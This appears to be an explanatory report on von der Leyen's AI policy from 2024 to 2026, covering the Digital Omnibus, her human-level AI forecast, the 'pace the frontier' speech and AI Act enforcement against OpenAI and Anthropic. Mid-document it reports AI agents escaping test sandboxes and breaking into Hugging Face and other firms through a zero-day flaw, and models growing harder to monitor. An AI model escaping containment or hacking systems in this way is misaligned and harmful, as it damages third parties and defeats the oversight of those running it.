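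One of the plans she repeated was the Cloud and AI Development Act, which she had first promised in 2024. The Commission proposed it in June 2026, after long delays, in a package on technological sovereignty. Its aims include tripling computing capacity in the EU and increasing demand for "sovereign" cloud services, which foreign governments and companies cannot control. In *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026), Margarida Silva of SOMO, a Dutch research centre that studies multinational companies, called the proposal's publication the biggest development since the 2025 speech. Giorgos Verdi of the Open Markets Institute said in the same article that the EU had still not managed to reduce its dependence in practice. The proposal was only three months old and not yet law, so it could hardly have reduced that dependence.

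### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that amends several laws, on 19 November 2025. One bill covers the AI Act and another covers laws on data, privacy and cybersecurity.

The Commission wanted to delay the AI Act's high-risk duties until technical standards were ready, with a final date after which the duties would apply regardless. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates. They reached a deal on the AI bill in May 2026, in time to stop the first high-risk duties from starting that August. The data and privacy bill went through separate and slower negotiations.

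| Duties under the AI Act | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |

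A company that sells software for ranking job applicants got sixteen more months to meet the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, but the makers of the most powerful models got no such extension.

The Commission had also proposed dropping a registration duty for companies that decide their product is not high-risk even though it falls in a listed area. Parliament and the Council kept that duty, which lets outsiders see who has claimed the exemption. They added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent.

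### Simplification or deregulation

Von der Leyen argues for simpler rules on the grounds that paperwork and national differences stop European companies from growing. In her 2025 speech she said that the Commission's earlier omnibus proposals, which dealt with other laws, would save companies €8 billion a year. In January 2026 she put a "conducive and predictable regulatory environment" first among her priorities and complained that companies met a new set of rules in every country they entered (von der Leyen, 2026, *Davos 2026*).

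The best argument for the delay was that the European standards bodies were late in writing the technical standards, which tell a company how to show, for example, that its training data are good enough. Without them, a small company would have had to guess how to comply or pay lawyers who would also be guessing. This justifies a later date, but announcing the change a few months before the original deadline did little for predictability, and companies that had prepared on time gained nothing.

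Critics thought the standards were a pretext. In November 2025, 127 civil society organisations and trade unions called the package the biggest rollback of digital rights in EU history. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business influence in Brussels, argued that large technology companies had shaped the package through lobbying. Its researcher Bram Vranken told Soares and Jahangir that the Commission had "teamed up with the tech industry to deregulate the digital rulebook".

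The timing gives that charge some support. In July 2025 the Champions Initiative, the group behind the €150 billion pledge, organised a letter in which more than 40 company heads asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause. Four months later the Commission proposed one for the high-risk rules. But the companies did not get the relief they had also requested for general-purpose models, and the list of high-risk uses stayed in place. "Deregulation" fits some of the Commission's proposals better than it fits the final AI law, which mostly postpones duties. The postponement still leaves the people whom the high-risk rules were meant to protect without them for more than a year.

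Some in industry thought the changes were too small. Roland Busch, the head of Siemens, had declined to sign an earlier appeal for a delay because he wanted the AI rules rewritten. He said Europe's problem was access to its data rather than a shortage of computing capacity, which was also an objection to the gigafactories. When the omnibus appeared, CCIA Europe, a lobby group whose members include large American technology companies, welcomed it as a first step and asked for a review of the whole digital rulebook.

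### Pressure from Washington

The American government wanted lighter rules too. At the Paris summit where von der Leyen launched InvestAI, Vice-President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. In August 2025, weeks after the EU and the United States reached a trade deal, President Trump threatened new tariffs on countries whose digital rules or taxes he considered discriminatory. Von der Leyen answered in her September speech, saying of environmental and digital rules, "We set our own standards. We set our own regulations."

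The Commission did enforce its digital laws against American companies that year. In April it fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, which limits the power of the largest platforms. In September it fined Google €2.95 billion for abusing its position in online advertising. The trade commissioner had reportedly delayed that decision because of the tariff talks. In December it fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Digital Services Act. The United States responded that month by barring Breton and four European campaigners against online hate and disinformation from the country. Von der Leyen said that Europe would protect freedom of speech.

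The Commission's enforcement broadly matched her words, though it was cautious. Its fines on Apple and Meta were far below the legal maximum of 10% of worldwide turnover. None of these cases tested the AI Act, because the Commission could not yet fine the makers of general-purpose models. The omnibus is harder to reconcile with her claim of independence. Five days after the Commission proposed it, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked lower steel tariffs to changes in EU digital rules. Commission officials denied that they were negotiating those rules with Washington. American pressure may have contributed to the proposal, but it is not needed to explain it, because European companies had their own reasons to want the delay.

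### The Democracy Shield and AI-generated disinformation

In her 2024 guidelines, von der Leyen had also promised a European Democracy Shield to counter foreign interference and disinformation. The Commission presented it on 12 November 2025. It is a plan rather than a law, and most of its measures depend on cooperation. Michael McGrath, the justice commissioner, led the work with Virkkunen. A new European Centre for Democratic Resilience would help governments share warnings, and a network of fact-checkers would work across the EU's languages. The Commission also planned to issue guidance on AI in elections and to work with online platforms on detecting and labelling AI-generated content.

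If a fabricated recording of a candidate spreads two days before an election, the binding duties come from laws other than the Shield. The AI Act requires publishers to label deepfakes and makers of AI tools to mark their output so that software can recognise it. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections. Under the Shield, fact-checkers and national authorities should identify the recording sooner and warn one another. A hostile government can still use its own tools and ignore the labelling rules, so detection matters more than labels in the worst cases.

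Labels are still useful against ordinary misuse of commercial tools. Yet a week after presenting the Shield, the Commission proposed in the Digital Omnibus that providers of AI tools already on the market should have until February 2027 to add the machine-readable marks. Parliament and the Council shortened that extension by two months, so the duty took effect for those tools on 2 December 2026.

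## Human-level AI and the call to slow frontier models, 2025–2026

On 20 May 2025, three months after announcing InvestAI, von der Leyen told the EU's annual budget conference that officials negotiating the current seven-year budget had not expected AI to "approach human reasoning" until about 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she added, as The National (2025) later reported. She was arguing for a more flexible EU budget. If a technology could arrive more than twenty years early, nobody could predict in 2025 what Europe would need in 2034, when the next budget ends.

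### Where the forecast came from

When critics pressed the Commission for its evidence, it disclosed after a lengthy process that von der Leyen had relied on statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI. In a November open letter published by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, 73 scientists asked her to withdraw the forecast, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). They called the executives' words "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology" in the letter, which the Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025) reproduces. The scientists also wanted her to check companies' claims about their products and seek impartial evidence, as RTÉ reported in *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*.

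The letter's signatories feared that the hype was feeding a speculative bubble and could weaken the Commission as a regulator. In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, Shrishak and Birhane (2025) traced the same expectation to the AI Continent plan, in which the Commission predicted a leap in capabilities from the next generation of frontier models. By then more than 200 scientists and scholars had signed the letter. Von der Leyen does not appear to have withdrawn the forecast or answered the signatories in public.

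The complaint about her sources seems right. All three executives gain when governments expect AI to improve quickly, and better evidence was available. The first full International AI Safety Report, which the EU had agreed at Bletchley Park to support, had come out four months before the budget speech.

### How the forecast turned out

The forecast has held up better than the scientists expected. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a 1946 claim about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart (The Decoder, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, May 2026). AI has since settled other well-known open problems in mathematics, and very few people could have produced any of these results.

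In open-ended research, models still tend to reuse existing ideas, stop at their first attempts and have difficulty identifying the key findings. They can also rate their own output above better human work.

A computer can check a mathematical proof, so a model can try many approaches and keep the one that works. Much other research has no such check, and someone has to judge which result matters. Von der Leyen said only that AI would "approach" human reasoning, and she was broadly right. If she had meant that AI could replace a competent researcher in 2026, she would probably have been wrong. Either way, the outcome doesn't make company heads a good source for a public forecast, since they would probably have said much the same if progress had stalled.

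### From Évian to the Hugging Face attack

A year later von der Leyen was worrying about access to the most capable models. At the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June 2026 she said that "the US and EU need to be strong partners in AI". American authorities had just forced Anthropic to block access to its latest models on national security grounds, according to The Sun Daily's *EU chief says Europe, US need to be ‘strong partners in AI’* (2026). Nine months after calling a European AI essential to Europe's independence, she was asking for closer ties with the government that had ordered the block. She had few alternatives because Europe had no comparable model ready, but a partnership would not stop Washington from issuing another such order.

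In July, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, could attack computer systems. The agents escaped the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reported that they used a zero-day flaw, a weakness unknown to the software's makers. Anthropic's agents also got out of test environments that summer. In all, agents hacked Hugging Face and three other firms, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

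On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging rival laboratories to improve their models more slowly. He also wanted outside evaluators to work inside the laboratories, and an exemption from American antitrust law. Without an exemption, competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking the law, even if their motive is safety. Altman and Elon Musk backed him the same day. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed three days later, arguing that competition already gives laboratories a reason to build safely.

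*Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) credits Amodei with the phrase "pace the frontier", but more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had already signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* in July. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Europe had already put much of Amodei's programme into law in August 2025, which Amodei did not mention.

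### The September 2026 speech

Von der Leyen took up the phrase in her State of the Union address on 16 September, four days after the essay. She warned that advanced models could enable hacking "on a level we never thought possible". She presented the summer's incidents, in which agents had escaped and inserted malicious code, as a sign of worse to come. She also worried about what she called "self-recursive models", apparently meaning AI that helps to build more capable AI. She told Parliament that the heads of the most advanced companies thought it was time to slow down on these, and said, "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too."

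She would therefore invite the main frontier laboratories to discuss how the Commission could "support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier" (The News International, *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks*, 2026). She gave no date, named no companies and did not specify what support might mean. The Commission enforces EU competition law, so it could help by saying in advance which safety agreements between rivals it would tolerate.

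The Commission would also work with Canada, the United Kingdom and others on model evaluation, early warning and ways to verify that developers have done what they promised. Much of this repeats her 2023 proposals at Bletchley Park, where she asked for common testing standards and a system of alerts. She now also supported slowing development, which she had not suggested in 2023.

The rest of the passage was about using AI. "I am an optimist that AI has the potential to benefit humanity," she said, according to the European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), provided that "we get it right". She argued that Europe could draw the greatest value from AI without developing frontier models itself, by moving AI off screens and into factories, hospitals, farms and energy grids. She promised "game changing initiatives" in November for five sectors where she said Europe had the data: health,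 transport, agriculture and food, advanced manufacturing, and defence and space.

This is a plausible economic strategy, since most of the gains from a general technology usually go to the many firms that use it, not the few that make it. But it fits poorly with her plans from the previous year. Nicole Lemke of the think tank interface told Soares and Jahangir that frontier expertise, including the ability to evaluate AI systems, compounds. She thinks Europe doesn't need to win the race to build ever larger models, but still needs technical depth in models and hardware. The order that had made Anthropic block access in June also counts against von der Leyen's claim, because it shows that a hospital or factory that relies on an American model can lose access overnight.

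Von der Leyen was much stricter about protecting children. The next day the Commission proposed an EU Kids Act that would bar children under 13 from social media and require platforms to prove that they are safe for children. The act was expected to cover AI chatbots too. Von der Leyen did not ask the makers of frontier models for similar proof before they train or release a new model.

### Should officials follow the developers?

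Her argument that officials should be as clear as the developers has some merit. Companies rarely ask to improve their products more slowly, and only the developers have studied their unreleased models closely. Such a warning is better evidence than the optimistic forecasts she relied on in 2025, although both came from Amodei and Altman.

Yet the developers were not "clear", since Zuckerberg had publicly disagreed the day before. A joint slowdown could also benefit the leading companies, which would keep their lead while spending less to defend it. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing stock market listings, so they had an interest in looking both powerful and responsible. If executives' agreement were used to justify a slowdown, a later change of mind would become a reason to speed up again.

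The summer's incidents were a sounder basis, because officials can investigate them without taking an executive's word. The incidents most directly support the case for better containment of models during tests. The case for a general slowdown also assumes that models are improving faster than people can learn to control them. That may be true, but von der Leyen based this claim largely on what the company heads had told her.

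Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute said she was "not thrilled with the AI part of the speech" and heard Amodei's rhetoric "being copied almost wholesale". She thought Europe knew it needed its own infrastructure but behaved as if it could advance only through large American companies. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory found it ironic that von der Leyen praised guardrails after the Digital Omnibus. That package, however, had not changed the duties for frontier models.

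In *„Wir wollen Künstliche Intelligenz“*, an article for the German digital-rights site netzpolitik.org, Rudl (2026) reported the complaint that the companies' apocalyptic warnings are hard to tell from a publicity campaign. On this view, democratic societies have to rein in the companies as well as the technology, and inviting the companies to discuss their own restraint does little to achieve this. Rudl also noted that von der Leyen lamented drying rivers in the same speech without connecting them to data centres' water use.

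Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, was more welcoming and called her "unusually direct". But he found the policy missing: clear red lines, independent evaluation of the most powerful systems, and an answer to what Europe will do if nobody can show that a system remains under human control. His criticism is the most useful because it applies whether or not the executives were sincere.

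Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) were divided. Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reported that sceptics pointed out that most leading developers are outside Europe. Others thought the EU already had the laws it needed. Michael McNamara, who led Parliament's work on the AI part of the omnibus, had said before the speech that the EU "has already legislated for exactly this scenario", according to LaCasse's *Frontier AI curbs, children's social media restrictions among priorities*. Brando Benifei, one of the MEPs who steered the AI Act through Parliament, wanted the Commission to enforce the act's duties fully.

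Axel Voss, an ally of von der Leyen and an MEP from her own Christian Democratic party, said that enforcement of the act was "not on the level" he would like and that her speech lacked ambition on digital matters, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. He also complained that the Commission had neglected liability, the question of who pays when AI causes damage.

### The China objection

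American officials and some technology executives argued that a slowdown would give China an advantage. If only American laboratories slow down, Chinese ones can catch up, and the world may have equally dangerous models and less influence over how their makers behave. Early reactions from China were discouraging. Rudl described a leadership unwilling to be told what to do and cited people there who spoke of Cold War tactics.

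The objection is strong against a slowdown that binds only one side, but weaker against one that both sides can check. An agreement with China would need reliable verification, so that part of von der Leyen's plan would be useful even if the laboratories ignored her invitation. The objection also depends on the leading country gaining from moving fast, which is less obvious when its own AI agents are breaking into companies.

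Europe has little frontier AI development to slow down, so it gives up almost nothing when von der Leyen endorses restraint at American companies. That makes her position easy to take and easy for Washington to dismiss. President Trump has called existential risk from AI a "hoax".

### Talks after the speech

Nearly three months later, there is no public sign that the laboratories have met von der Leyen as a group. In late September, she and her commissioners had still not decided whether to tighten regulation, given the possible disadvantages for Europe if other countries did not follow.

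Finland and Norway called for a global body to monitor AI safety. Twenty more countries signed their proposal and the EU supported it, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. After the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, von der Leyen saw an opening to talk with American lawmakers about global AI rules, but she expected progress to be slow. Uuk also reported that Henna Virkkunen, her executive vice-president for technology, was pursuing an agreement through the G7, the G20 and the UN.

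EU leaders held their first summit devoted to AI in Dublin on 13 November. António Costa, president of the European Council, where national leaders meet, had called it, saying that a "first dedicated discussion, at leaders' level, is now needed". The guests reflected the two halves of von der Leyen's speech. Arthur Mensch, head of Mistral, spoke for European industry, and Geoffrey Hinton, who had signed the extinction statement, spoke for caution. According to Stanciuc, the agenda put competitiveness first, with funding, red tape and guardrails to discuss, and peace talks on Ukraine were added at short notice. Euronews' *EU leaders discuss how to boost Europe's AI industry* (2026) reported that the leaders debated how to build an AI industry while making sure the technology develops responsibly.

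Von der Leyen had promised her sector initiatives for November, and the Commission then held an Apply AI Summit in Brussels on 17 November. The next day Jim Hagemann Snabe, the special envoy for industrial AI, explained his approach to officials from the member states. A blueprint for the industrial AI strategy was still to come.

### Enforcing the AI Act against frontier developers

The AI laboratories' duties under the AI Act began in August 2025, and the Commission and national authorities started enforcing the act on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission can now demand information from the makers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and restrict their sale in the EU. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission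 cannot set the pace of research in California, but access to the European market gives it some leverage.

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by October the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic. Lawyers disagreed about whether the act covers what happened. It generally exempts testing before a model's release, and OpenAI's models escaped during a test. On a strict reading, the act therefore doesn't cover the most alarming incident of the year, although lawmakers wrote it partly to prevent such incidents.

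A good counterargument is that the act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks from development as well as from sale and use. The exemption makes most sense for experiments that stay in the laboratory, and Hugging Face was not part of one. The Commission would have a stronger case if the escaped models were versions of products already on sale, because OpenAI would then plainly have duties under the act, and a weaker case if OpenAI had never released them.

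In November the Commission sent both companies further questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their safety and security practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Three civil society groups, joined by two MEPs and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to make sure the Commission goes further if the answers are inadequate. They listed the steps available to it, from evaluating a model to fining its maker or removing the model from the market. They also noted that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. That will be hard to do quickly, because the AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 people.

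On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI. Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026) carried the story from Reuters. The investigations would be the first under the rules for general-purpose models and could begin in December, though Faisal reported that a decision might slip into January. On 6 December the Commission was still "currently assessing" the companies' replies.
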